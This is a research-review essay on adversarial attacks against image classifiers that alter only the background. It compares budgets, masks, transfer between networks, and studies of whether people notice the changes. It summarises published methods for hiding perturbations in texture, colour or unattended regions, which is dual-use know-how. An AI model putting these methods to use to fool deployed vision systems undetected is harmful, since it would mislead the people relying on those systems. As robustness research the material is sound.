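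The linear estimate implies that an attack confined to a quarter of the picture needs four times the per-pixel limit of a whole-image attack, if the gradient has the same average size everywhere. If the limit is on the Euclidean norm instead, the perturbation needs to be only twice as large, because the required norm is inversely proportional to the square root of the background's share of the picture.

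*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves a similar result for linear classifiers. If the perturbation must lie in a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional image space, the smallest one that works is about √(d/m) times as large as the smallest unrestricted one, or 10 times as large when m is 1 per cent of d. The theorem is only a rough guide to backgrounds, because background pixels are not a random selection and the network may be much less sensitive to them than to the object.

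Reddy and Gujral measured the effect of area by attacking Inception v3 on 50 ImageNet pictures and limiting the changes to a central region, whose size they varied. PGD could change each value by up to 0.02, about 5 intensity levels, and ran for up to 250 rounds. They also tried the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which has no fixed limit per value and instead minimises a combination of the perturbation's squared size and the margin.

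| Share of the picture open to change | PGD success | Carlini–Wagner success | PGD rounds, relative to the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 82% | 1 |
| 75% | 100% | 88% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 84% | 82% | 4.9 |
| 25% | 36% | 72% | 23.6 |

PGD succeeded just as often when a quarter of the picture was off limits, presumably because its budget was larger than it needed. When more of the picture was off limits, its success fell quickly. The Carlini–Wagner attack's success fell less, probably because it can make larger changes when fewer pixels are available. These results show the effect of area, but not of the background itself, because the object is usually in the centre. The 2025 experiment also used a network from 2015.

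Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020), in *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples*, came closer to a background test by limiting the changes to a frame around the edge of the picture. They set no limit on the size of the changes and measured how large they became in attacks that also fooled a second network. With a frame covering 17 per cent of the picture, the largest change to any value was on average about two to six times as large as in the whole-image attack. In one pairing of networks it reached 0.20, or 51 levels. With a frame covering 45 per cent, the ratio was about 1.7 to 4.5. The linear estimate gives ratios of 5.9 for the narrower frame and 2.2 for the wider one, so it has the right order of magnitude but does not account for the large differences between networks.

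The pictures from the 2019 test follow the same pattern. In the five where Rothberg and colleagues changed at least 48 per cent of the pixels, the final confidence in the correct class was at most 2.4 in a million, compared with about 97 to 657 in a million in the four where they changed less than 37 per cent. But changing a small background can still be enough to lower the confidence sharply. For a hammer, changing 15.5 per cent of the pixels lowered it from 0.93 to 0.0004.

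A budget can also limit how many pixels change rather than how much each one changes. The strictest limit is a single pixel, which may take any value. In *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021), one-pixel attacks on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 succeeded for 43.4 per cent of the pictures when the pixel could be anywhere, and for 18.2 per cent when it had to be in the background.

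### Aiming for a particular wrong label

The success rates reported by Rothberg and colleagues, Li and Chen, and Reddy and Gujral are all for untargeted attacks. Under the same mask and budget, a targeted attack can't succeed more often than the best possible untargeted one, because any perturbation that produces the target label also produces a wrong label.

A targeted attack can still work very well if the changes can be visible. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add a secondary object, which they call a carrier, to the background. They then had the generator rebuild the picture while gradients from ResNet-50 steered it towards the target label. They tested 20 subjects, such as a particular dog or teapot, with 30 target classes each. ResNet-50 gave the target label to 93.3 per cent of the pictures without a carrier, and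 to 95.0 or 96.5 per cent of those with a carrier from another class, depending on how they added the carrier. A third method, which created the carrier and attacked at the same time, reached only 29.7 per cent.

Jiang and colleagues did not mask the gradient, so their attack could also change the main subject slightly and is not purely a background attack. To find out how much the carrier mattered, they painted it white in 1,130 successful pictures made with one of the methods. ResNet-50 no longer gave the target label in 597 of these (52.8 per cent). In the rest, the other changes were enough to produce the target label.

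### Transfer to other networks

A perturbation is computed from one network's gradients, and another network may have different gradients at the same pixels, so the attack may not transfer. Ozbulak and colleagues measured how much masking reduces transfer between AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, three convolutional networks from 2012 to 2015. For each pairing, they took 2,000 whole-image attacks that had already transferred and repeated them with changes limited to the centre, the frame or randomly chosen pixels. On average, 76 per cent still transferred. Because this figure covers only attacks that had already transferred, the rate for all pictures would be lower. If 30 per cent of whole-image attacks transferred, the masked versions would succeed on about 23 per cent of all pictures. The missing budget matters here too, since the masked attacks could make up for the smaller area with larger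 changes.

Targeted attacks transfer less well. The pictures that Jiang and colleagues made without a carrier fooled ResNet-50 93.3 per cent of the time, but on other networks the target was among the top five labels only 2.2 per cent of the time. Carriers from another class raised this to between 3.0 and 7.2 per cent, and carriers from the target class to between 34.2 and 55.1 per cent. The last figures are hard to count as deception, because if the target is "school bus" and the background contains a school bus, the network may simply have recognised it.

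Untargeted attacks that redraw the whole background transfer much better, even to newer networks. *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) used an image generator to fill in new backgrounds for 1,000 ImageNet pictures, and adjusted the generator's internal values using ResNet-50's gradients to raise its loss. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 2.0 per cent. The accuracy of six other networks, including four transformers, fell from between 95.5 and 99.1 per cent to between 14.0 and 32.1 per cent.

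Networks trained on captioned pictures lost less accuracy. Seven versions of CLIP fell from an average of 77.4 to 32.9 per cent, and seven versions of EVA-CLIP, a later model of the same type, fell from 91.7 to 64.2 per cent. Some of the drop comes from redrawing the background at all, since EVA-CLIP scored 84.0 per cent when the generator worked from a plain description of the original picture, without gradients from ResNet-50. Adjusting the backgrounds to fool ResNet-50 lowered EVA-CLIP's accuracy by about 20 more points, although the attack never used EVA-CLIP's own gradients. The attack did not limit how much each pixel could change, so these figures don't show how well a faint background perturbation would transfer to the same networks.

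## Is the background a better place to attack than the object?

The better target depends mainly on what changes the attacker is allowed to make. If only a few pixels may change, the object is the better target, and several experiments support this. If every pixel may change by a few intensity levels, a large background can do more damage than the object, even though each background pixel matters less. The evidence for this is less direct.

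### Changing a single pixel

*Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* uses one-pixel attacks to compare the object and the background, so the number of changed pixels is the same for both. The researchers separated object from background in 500 CIFAR-10 photographs with GrabCut, a program that a person guides by hand. For 420 ImageNet photographs, they used a segmentation network and checked its outlines. They searched for the most damaging pixel with differential evolution, which needs no gradients. The search starts with 400 candidates, each a position and a colour, and combines them into new ones. A new candidate replaces an old one if it lowers the confidence in the correct class further.

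| Network | Photographs | Success, whole image | Success, object | Success, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | CIFAR-10 | 12.8% | 11.8% | 6.2% |
| NiN | CIFAR-10 | 21.0% | 19.2% | 9.8% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 43.4% | 41.6% | 18.2% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 11.2% | 10.7% | 6.9% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.0% |

Keeping the pixel on the object lowered the attack's success rate only slightly, while keeping it in the background lowered the rate by 38 to 73 per cent. Some of the ImageNet figures rest on very few pictures, however. For ResNet-50, the attack succeeded 13 times on the object and 4 times in the background.

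Changing a background pixel also seldom fools the model on an image where changing an object pixel would not. On CIFAR-10, the success rates of attacks on VGG-16 through the object and through the background add up to 59.8 per cent, but the rate for the whole image is 43.4 per cent. If the search found every vulnerable pixel, at least nine in ten of the images misclassified after a change to a background pixel can also be misclassified by changing a pixel on the object.

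However, the search missed some attacks that would have worked. On VGG-16, changing up to five background pixels succeeded less often than changing up to three (48.2 against 51.4 per cent), although an attacker with five pixels can always leave two unchanged. The researchers also ran nine targeted searches on each picture, one for each wrong class. If a picture counts as a success when any of the nine worked, the success rate with one pixel was 42.8 per cent on the object and 20.2 per cent in the background. With five pixels, the rates were 90.6 and 66.8 per cent. The object rate therefore fell from 2.1 times the background rate to 1.4 times, partly because it was approaching 100 per cent.

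### Attacks that stay on the object

Some researchers design attacks that leave the background unchanged. They argue that the object largely determines the label and often has more texture, which hides noise. Dong, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Superpixel-Guided Attentional Adversarial Attack*, found that perturbing the background was less useful than perturbing the salient object, the one that stands out. Their attack remained effective even though it changes only salient regions and changes all the pixels in a superpixel, a small patch of similar pixels, by the same amount.

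Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) directly compared attacks on the object and the background in *Saliency Attack*. They separated the two regions with a network that marks salient objects, then attacked Inception v3 without using its gradients. Their search splits the picture into blocks 16 pixels wide and tries raising or lowering each block by 0.05, or about 13 intensity levels. It then divides the most damaging block into smaller ones and keeps the changes that help the attack. The results below are for 1,000 ImageNet pictures. MAD (most apparent distortion) estimates how visible the change is, and lower values mean it is less visible.

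| Region open to change | Success | Average queries | Pixels changed | Euclidean norm | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salient region | 93.6% | 1,958 | 3.8% | 3.71 | 12.9 |
| Everything else | 78.2% | 3,128 | 6.5% | 4.94 | 21.6 |
| Whole image | 95.5% | 2,563 | 4.2% | 3.84 | 16.4 |

The salient region was a better target than the background on every measure. The gap in success rates widened to 86.2 against 57.0 per cent when Dai and colleagues counted only successes with a MAD of at most 30, which they treat as basically imperceptible.

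The background was the worse place to attack, even though it was larger. It made up roughly 65 per cent of the picture on average, since another attack in the paper, which changes every pixel of the salient region, changed 35.5 per cent. But the block search used only about a tenth of the background. It looks for a few blocks with a strong effect and stops when the label is wrong, so it never combines weak effects from across the whole background.

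The same paper has evidence that altering the background helps attacks that spread their changes widely. Square Attack, which normally alters 99 per cent of the pixels, succeeded 98.3 per cent of the time within 3,000 queries, but 87.5 per cent of the time when Dai and colleagues restricted it to the salient region. With 10,000 queries the rates were 99.6 and 96.0 per cent, so altering only the salient region was usually enough when the attack was allowed more queries.

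*Object-Attentional Untargeted Adversarial Attack* (Zhou, Wang and Zhu, 2022) reports smaller gains from avoiding the background. Its attack builds on SimBA, a black-box method that picks one colour value of one pixel at random, raises or lowers it by a fixed step, and keeps the change if the confidence in the correct class falls. The attack restricts SimBA to pixels on the object. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, ResNet-50 failed 99.7 per cent of the time with or without this restriction, but the restriction reduced the average number of queries from 1,538 to 1,465 and the average Euclidean norm of the perturbation from 4.21 to 4.04.

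Zhou and colleagues found larger gains when the pictures came only from classes that their object detector had learned. For ResNet-50, the queries fell from 1,462 to 1,216 and the norm from 4.17 to 3.82. They did not run SimBA on the background alone, so their results show only that the object is a somewhat better place to attack than the whole picture. The attack also changes few values, since a norm of 4.04 with a step of 0.2 corresponds to about 400 of the more than 100,000 values in a typical input.

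### Where unrestricted attacks put their noise

Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that attacks allowed to change any pixel often do not concentrate on the object, which suggests that the object is not always the better target. They averaged the perturbations from five attacks on ResNet-50 and saw no concentration in the regions likely to contain objects. In a photograph of an elephant, an iterative version of FGSM changed every part except where the pixels were already saturated.

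FGSM and its variants change a pixel with a tiny effect as much as one with a large effect, so where their changes fall is weak evidence of which pixels are useful. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) notes that there is almost no reason for an attack that minimises the largest change to limit how many pixels it alters. JSMA provides better evidence for attacking the background, because it selects individual pixels by their expected effect on the label. The same paper reports that these pixels often lie in the empty space around the object.

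By contrast, *FineFool* (2018) reports that gradient-based perturbations in its experiments were concentrated near the object, especially along its contour. Its explanation is that backgrounds have little useful texture, so the network filters them out before the last layers.

Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, put a number on the balance between the two regions. Their attack has no fixed budget. It maximises the loss minus a penalty for the size of the perturbation, which they measured either by the Euclidean norm or by LPIPS. They then calculated a foreground-to-background ratio:

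F2B = [Σ |dᵢ| pᵢ / Σ pᵢ] / [Σ |dᵢ| (1 − pᵢ) / Σ (1 − pᵢ)]

Here |dᵢ| is the size of the change at pixel i, and pᵢ is a segmentation network's estimate of the probability that the pixel belongs to the object. The numerator is the average change on the object and the denominator is the average change in the background, so a ratio of 1 means the noise is equally dense in both.

| Dataset | F2B with the Euclidean penalty | F2B with the LPIPS penalty |
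|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 1.42 |
| ImageNet-100 (100 ImageNet classes) | 1.16 | 1.06 |

The noise was denser on the object in all four cases. Using LPIPS moved some of it to the background, presumably because the network inside LPIPS responds more to objects, so background changes increase the LPIPS distance less.

F2B can be above 1 even when most of the noise is in the background. Suppose an object covers 25 of 100 pixels and each of its pixels changes by 3 levels, while the other 75 change by 2. F2B is 1.5, but the changes add up to 75 levels on the object and 150 in the background.

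The better region to attack also depends on the network. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) looked for distortions that affect one network more than another. AlexNet was more sensitive than ResNet-50 to distortions of high-contrast texture, and less sensitive to distortions of relatively smooth areas. The researchers then blurred one region at a time. Blurring the background concentrated AlexNet's distortion more strongly on the object. Blurring the object shifted AlexNet's distortion away from it and ResNet-50's towards it. The object may therefore sometimes seem the better target because of its texture, which photographers often preserve when they blur the background.

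### How the budget changes the answer

The linear estimate used earlier shows why the kind of budget matters. Suppose an object covers 20 per cent of a 224 by 224 picture, which gives it about 30,106 values and the background 120,422. Let the margin have an average gradient size of 0.006 on the object and 0.002 in the background, so that each object value matters three times as much. If each value may change by two intensity levels, the margin falls by

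object: (2/255) × 0.006 × 30,106 ≈ 1.42

background: (2/255) × 0.002 × 120,422 ≈ 1.89

The background wins because it is four times as large and its gradients are only three times as weak. A limit on the Euclidean norm weakens this advantage, since the effect then grows with the square root of the number of values. With a norm of 2, and gradients of equal size within each region, the margin falls by

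object: 2 × 0.006 × √30,106 ≈ 2.08

background: 2 × 0.002 × √120,422 ≈ 1.39

A limit on the number of pixels removes the advantage of size almost entirely. If the attacker may change 400 pixels, or 1,200 values, each by half the full range, the margin falls by

object: 1,200 × 0.5 × 0.006 = 3.6

background: 1,200 × 0.5 × 0.002 = 1.2

If the correct class was ahead by 1.7, only the background attack succeeds under the per-value limit, and only the object attack succeeds under either of the other limits. The last calculation is the roughest, because gradients may change a lot across half the range. An attacker would also choose the pixels with the strongest gradients instead of average ones, and a larger region has more pixels to choose from.

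An attack that changes only a small share of the pixels, all in the background, can still succeed if the changes are large. *LaVAN* (2018) places visible noise in a patch covering at most 2 per cent of the picture, away from the main object. In the example above, changing 2 per cent of all values by half the range would lower the margin by about 3.0, even with the weak background gradients.

When an attack is limited in how much it can change each pixel value, the size of the area it can change can matter a great deal. In Reddy and Gujral's masking experiments, the success rate of FGSM fell from 76 to 22 per cent when it could change only a quarter of the picture. An attack counted as successful if it produced the intended wrong label or drop in confidence.

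With the Euclidean penalty, the attack changes each pixel roughly in proportion to its gradient, so the F2B ratios of 1.16 and 1.69 suggest that gradients are roughly 1.2 to 1.7 times as strong on the object as on the background. If so, the background should be the better target under a limit per value once it covers more than about 54 per cent of an ImageNet-100 picture or 63 per cent of a CIFAR-10 picture, as it does in many photographs. But this is an inference from averages over many pictures and several gradient steps. A direct test would run masked PGD with the same ε on the object and then on the background of the same pictures. The searches of Dai and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues can't replace this test, because they change only a small share of the values.

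### Different outlines and different objects

The result can also depend on how researchers outline the object. Zhou and colleagues tested both the detector's rectangular box and the part of the box that overlaps a map of the salient region. On Inception v3, SimBA needed 3,785 queries on average when it attacked the whole image. Restricting it to the box raised the average to 4,079, while restricting it to the overlap lowered it to 3,573, so avoiding the background seems to help only with the second outline.

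A salient region may not contain the labelled object. In one of Zhou and colleagues' pictures, the label was "keyboard", but the network marked the computer screen as salient. An attack on the rest of that picture would count as a background attack in a comparison like Dai and colleagues', even though it could change the keyboard.

Results also differ between classes, which averages do not show. In the random-noise tests of Moayeri and colleagues, networks were often more sensitive to noise in the background than on the object, for birds as well as ships. Random noise is a poor guide to faint attacks, but an attacker who can compute gradients does not need a general rule. They can add up the gradient sizes in each region of the picture and attack the region with the larger total. Attacking either region would often work. Li and Chen's black-box attack succeeded on at least 90 per cent of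 pictures without touching the box around the object.

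## Why do people fail to notice these changes?

People can miss a background perturbation because it is too faint for the eye to detect or because their attention is elsewhere. A hint can show which reason applies. Suppose someone compares a photograph with its altered version, finds no difference, and is then told which patch of sky to inspect. If they still find no difference, the change is too faint for them to detect, but if they now see it at once, they missed it earlier because they were not attending to the sky.

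### What the eye can detect

People see a pattern only if its contrast, the difference in brightness relative to the surroundings, exceeds a threshold. Between two large adjoining areas, a difference of about 1 per cent can be enough. On most screens, light output grows roughly as the pixel value to the power of 2.2, so raising a mid-grey pixel by 4 intensity levels, from 128 to 132, makes it about 7 per cent brighter ((132/128)^2.2 ≈ 1.07). A step of that size across the middle of a wall would be easy to see.

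Adversarial noise is harder to see because it is fine-grained. The eye is most sensitive to patterns that repeat a few times per degree of visual angle, and its sensitivity drops steeply for finer ones. On a screen with 96 pixels per inch, viewed from 57 centimetres, one degree covers about 38 pixels, so noise that alternates from one pixel to the next repeats 19 times per degree, well past the peak. Enlarging the picture to four times its width brings this down to about 5, close to the peak, so noise that is invisible at normal size may become visible when someone zooms in.

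The eye is also less sensitive to differences in colour than in brightness, and blue contributes little to brightness. *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) illustrates this with a bright green square. Random noise of up to 15 levels is visible when added to the square's green values, but the same noise is invisible when added to its blue values. JPEG compression also exploits the eye's low sensitivity to fine detail and colour.

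Texture raises the threshold further, an effect called masking. Ho and Wookey (2020), in *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI*, reproduce an example from earlier vision research in which the same amount of noise is more noticeable in the sky of a photograph than on its rocks. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, use a model that puts numbers on masking. For each pixel, it estimates the just-noticeable difference (JND), the smallest change that people can see there:

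JND = TM + LA − 0.3 · min(TM, LA)

The texture masking term, TM, grows with the strength of the local texture. The luminance adaptation term, LA, depends on the average brightness b around the pixel. In the brighter half of the range, LA = 3 + 3(b − 127)/128, which gives about 3 levels at mid-grey and 6 at white. LA is much higher in very dark areas. The last term corrects for the overlap between the two effects.

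On a flat wall with an average brightness of 128, TM is zero and the threshold is about 3.0 levels. On gravel of the same brightness, with an illustrative TM of 12, the threshold is 12 + 3.0 − 0.9 = 14.1 levels. Noise of plus or minus 4 levels exceeds the threshold on the wall but is less than a third of the threshold on the gravel.

Visual acuity also falls by roughly half within two or three degrees of the point of gaze. On the screen described above, a picture 299 pixels wide covers about 8 degrees. When someone looks at an object in the centre, the background near the left and right edges is about 4 degrees away, where fine noise is harder to see. The noise becomes easier to see if their attention shifts and they look directly at the background.

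### Where people look

When people look at a scene, their eyes jump from point to point several times a second and tend to land on objects, faces and other informative details. They can miss large changes to anything they aren't attending to, which psychologists call change blindness. In *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) alternated two versions of a photograph with a short blank in between. The blank hid the flicker that would otherwise have drawn attention to the change. Observers often needed many alternations to find even large changes, and they took longer when the change was to something of marginal interest.

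Those changes were large, such as an object that disappeared, so the experiment does not show how attention affects faint noise. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) offer some evidence on smaller changes in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*. They recruited 68 people online and analysed the answers of the 42 who passed every attention check. Participants strengthened a change until they just noticed it, with no time limit. In one photograph of a cat, the researchers changed 288 red values. Participants noticed the change at a median of 62 levels when the altered values were scattered at random, compared with 37 when they were around the cat's eyes.

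Attention to the cat's eyes may explain the difference, but the pixels there were also close together and may have formed a more visible patch. The test does not separate these explanations.

In most visibility studies, participants know to look for changes, and in many they also see the original image, so inattention affects the results less. People who sort photographs for a living usually have neither a warning nor an original to compare, so inattention probably helps an attack go unnoticed more in practice than in these experiments.

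### Smooth walls and gravel

The claim that backgrounds hide noise is therefore only partly right. Grass, gravel and foliage hide it, but a clear sky or a painted wall can reveal it. The usual measures of distortion miss this difference. PSNR, for example, depends only on the mean squared change (MSE):

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Changing every value by plus or minus 4 levels gives an MSE of 16 and a PSNR of 36.1 decibels, whether the background is a flat wall or gravel. Using a mask to limit the same change to half the picture raises the PSNR to 39.1 decibels, but the altered pixels are just as visible. If a rule required only 36.1 decibels, the attacker could increase the change in that half to 5.7 levels and make it more visible.

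Measurements by Sen and colleagues show how much the size of a just-noticeable change can depend on its type. On a photograph of a macaw, participants just noticed a PGD perturbation at a median Euclidean norm of 1,049, measured in intensity levels. When every value instead moved by the same amount towards the middle of the range, they just noticed the change at 4,402. The picture has 268,203 values, so the two changes, equally noticeable by this test, had PSNRs of 42.0 and 29.5 decibels. One likely reason for the difference is that PGD adds grain to smooth areas, while the other change mostly weakens existing contrasts.

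Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2019) show such grain in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*. They attacked a photograph of an umbrella with the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD, until Inception v3 labelled it a slug, and patterns appeared in the smooth parts of the picture. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) notes the same problem with the Carlini–Wagner attack.

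A mask can also make a change easier to see, because it creates a boundary. In the study by Sen and colleagues, participants viewing a photograph of a panda noticed an equal-sized change to all values at a median of 9.5 levels. When the same kind of change covered only a central square of 101 by 101 pixels, they noticed it at 6 levels, probably because they could see the edge of the square. The boundary of faint noise should be less obvious. If the mask follows the object's outline, the outline may help to hide the boundary. A rectangular box hides it less well, because its sides often cross open background.

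### Attacks that hide their changes

Several attacks put their changes where people are less likely to see them. The method of Göpfert and colleagues does not favour the background as such, but looks for complex regions anywhere in the picture. For each pixel, it counts the grey values in the surrounding area and calculates their entropy:

S = −Σ p · log p

Here p is the share of the area's pixels that have a particular grey value. On a perfectly flat wall, one value has a share of 1, so the entropy is zero. If 16 values are equally common, the entropy is 4 bits. The researchers turned the entropy into a map E, which replaces the mask M in each step of a targeted attack. E can also have values between 0 and 1, but in their user study it was 1 where the entropy exceeded 4.2 and 0 elsewhere. A lawn would probably exceed this threshold, but a clear sky would not.

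Restricting which pixels the attack can change makes it need more rounds. In a demonstration with randomly shaped maps, it needed 14 rounds when the average of E was 0.43, 17 when it was 0.14 and 86 when it was 0.04. With more rounds, the attack makes larger changes to the pixels that remain available. The entropy-based attack also left some traces around sharp edges. This may be because the smooth pixels next to an edge have high entropy, even though noise on them is still visible.

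Zhao and colleagues hide changes in colour instead. They modified the Carlini–Wagner attack to minimise the perceived colour difference, measured by the CIEDE2000 formula, rather than the Euclidean norm. They also built a faster version that alternates between changing the picture until the classifier gives the target label and reducing the colour difference once it does. All three attacks in the table produced the target label on all 1,000 test pictures. The table's figures are for the longest searches.

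| Attack on Inception v3 | Euclidean norm | Largest change, in levels | Total colour difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.92 | 8.5 | 114.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner with colour distance | 1.22 | 15.6 | 67.8 |
| Alternating steps | 1.13 | 17.0 | 57.1 |

The alternating attack doubled the largest change but halved the colour difference. This comparison favours the new attacks because colour difference is the quantity they minimise, and the result was not checked in a user study. The method also works poorly in smooth areas with weak colours, such as an overcast sky or a grey wall. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried adding a weight for texture, which moved changes out of the smooth areas.

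Bassett, Graves and Reilly (2020), in *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, describe an attack that takes both colour and texture into account. They measure colour changes in CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances are meant to look like equal differences. Three changes to pure blue that were the same size in RGB had CIELAB distances of 3, 17 and 77. The attack also scales the limit on each pixel's change by the output of a filter that responds to edges. In a photograph of a submarine, it left the sky almost unchanged and made larger changes in the water.

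Bassett and colleagues' attack fooled Inception v3 on 91 of 100 pictures, while an iterated FGSM fooled it on all 100. They judged how visible the changes were using NIMA, a network that predicts how people would rate a picture's quality. Their attack changed the NIMA score the least, but a small change in predicted quality doesn't guarantee that people would miss the perturbation.

Wang and colleagues use the just noticeable difference (JND) to set the size of the change at each pixel. They apply this method to transfer attacks, which usually need larger changes. A version that works on spatial frequencies raised the attacks' average success rate by more than 10 per cent at similar visual quality.

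These methods depend on the picture having enough texture. Ho and Wookey restricted FGSM to textured pixels in 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and judged the results themselves. The attack sometimes looked better than ordinary FGSM, but in pictures with little texture it concentrated the changes in a few pixels and looked worse. They also tried to change colour while keeping brightness roughly constant, but this failed and produced what they call "rainbow snow". They had ignored that green contributes more to brightness than blue, so the brightness probably did vary.

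If a background is half wall and half gravel, an attacker can still benefit from changing only the gravel. By the linear estimate, this requires doubling the change there from 4 levels to 8, if the gradients are equally strong in both halves. In the JND example, 4 levels was above the wall's threshold of 3.0, but 8 levels is still well below the gravel's threshold of 14.1.

### Why norms predict visibility poorly

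A useful measure of visibility would give low values to changes people can't see and high values to changes they can. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that the common norms fail on both counts. Slightly rotating or shifting a 32-by-32-pixel photograph can alter at least 3,010 of its 3,072 values while the picture looks much the same. To show that norms can also be low for visible changes, they made two altered versions of each picture, one meant to fool only the classifier and the other to fool people too. The changes in the two versions had similar norms but were arranged differently.

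The researchers asked 399 people to label 25 pictures each, choosing from ten options. The task took each person about six minutes. The table gives the participants' average accuracy.

| Pictures and size of change | Unaltered | Meant to fool the classifier | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, just under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
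| CIFAR-10, maximum change of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the digits, a researcher edited the pictures by hand to mislead people. For the photographs, the attack raised the structural similarity (SSIM) to the original in one version and lowered it in the other, so the arrangement of the changes made a large difference even when the norm was the same. But these changes were much larger than the faint ones in most background attacks. A maximum of 0.1 is about 25 levels, and a Euclidean norm of 6 on such small pictures means a typical change of about 28 levels per value. The study also measured whether people could still name the object, which they can often do in a visibly noisy picture.

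Sen and colleagues found a way to test all the norms of this family at once. Two perturbations that change the same number of values by the same amount have the same norm, whichever version one uses, so people should notice both at the same strength if these norms matched human perception. But in the cat photograph, participants noticed 288 changed values at 37 levels in one place and 62 in another. Of the measures tested, the 3-norm, which adds up the cubes of the changes, came closest to people's judgements, but it still varied considerably.

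Better measures take the picture's content into account, but they can also fail. When Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of two actors in a picture, the SSIM between the original and the altered version was 0.95. Adding random noise to the original gave a lower SSIM of 0.87, although the people in it were unchanged. For *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues collected human ratings of attacked pictures and used them to test fifteen possible replacements for the norms. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), people judge similarity directly during the attack. In one experiment, 20 participants were each shown up to 20 altered pictures and picked the five that looked closest to an original.

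Evidence on measures based on neural networks seems contradictory. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) reports a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and how often people saw a difference. But Sen and colleagues found that distances in Inception v3's last hidden layer matched human judgements poorly. On the macaw image, this distance was 13.6 for a just-noticeable PGD perturbation but only 1.8 for just-noticeable scattered dots.

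The two studies used different measures, which may explain the disagreement. LPIPS combines several layers of a network, and the version with the best correlation used AlexNet. Sen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer of the network that PGD was attacking, and the attack is likely to disturb that layer far more than it disturbs human vision. The correlation of 0.94 was also calculated from averages for different attacks and budgets, so LPIPS may be less reliable for a single picture.

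### How often people see the changes

More direct evidence comes from asking people whether they can see a difference. Besides the studies by Göpfert and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues, two experiments tested noise with fixed budgets. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) used faces, and *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) used pictures made to fool models that answer questions about images. *IAP* (2025) tested small patches placed where they are hard to see. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) tested large changes of colour and texture.

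| Study | Participants | What they saw | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Göpfert and colleagues | 35 | 240 pairs, 5 seconds each | Identical or different? | Mostly "different" for BIM, mostly "identical" for the entropy-based attack |
| *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* | 598 | Pairs, 3 seconds each | Which is realistic? | Altered picture chosen 47.6% of the time (colour) and 43.3% (texture) |
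| Laidlaw and colleagues | Online workers, about 1,000 answers per budget | Two pictures in turn, 1 second each, with a 0.25-second blank between them | Same or different? | "Different" for 7%, 11% and 39% of pairs at 2, 4 and 8 levels |
| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* | Volunteers | Faces | Which is altered? | Chance at 4 levels, 60.8% correct at 8 |
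| *IAP* | 28, all with a machine-learning background | 20 pairs | Which is altered, or both, or neither? | 4.2% detected, against 94.5% for a comparison attack |
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* | 10 groups | 50 single pictures, half of them altered | Altered or clean? | 42% of altered pictures flagged at 16 levels, 27.4% at 8 |

Laidlaw and colleagues also included pairs of identical pictures, and participants called 4.1 per cent of these different. A simple correction treats this as the rate of false alarms and assumes that people who saw nothing guessed "different" equally often. The share of pairs in which they really saw a change is then

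(share called different − 0.041) / (1 − 0.041)

This gives about 3 per cent at 2 levels, 7 per cent at 4 and 36 per cent at 8. In the face study, too, many viewers began to detect changes somewhere between 4 and 8 levels. However, both studies used particular kinds of noise. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, computed their noise against adversarially trained classifiers, and noise made for an ordinary classifier may look different.

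How people view the images also matters. In Sen and colleagues' experiment, people could switch back and forth between versions, and they noticed the PGD noise on the macaw at a typical change of only about 2 levels per value. Laidlaw and colleagues showed each picture for one second with a blank in between, much as in the experiments on change blindness. A budget that keeps changes unnoticed in a brief glance may not do so when someone can switch between the two files.

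The answers a study allows can make an attack look better hidden than it is. Participants in the *IAP* study could say that both pictures looked clean, so someone with only a weak suspicion did not have to pick one. If they had been forced to choose, they might have been right more often than the 4.2 per cent suggests. That figure is still far below the 94.5 per cent for the comparison attack.

In the 2026 study's second test, all 40 pictures were altered, at 16 levels, by four attacks. The researchers told ten participants that half were altered and asked them to pick the 20 most suspicious. People picked 84 per cent of the pictures from one attack and about 30 per cent from each of the two least visible ones. Because everyone had to pick half, these figures rank the attacks but do not measure how often people would notice any of them.

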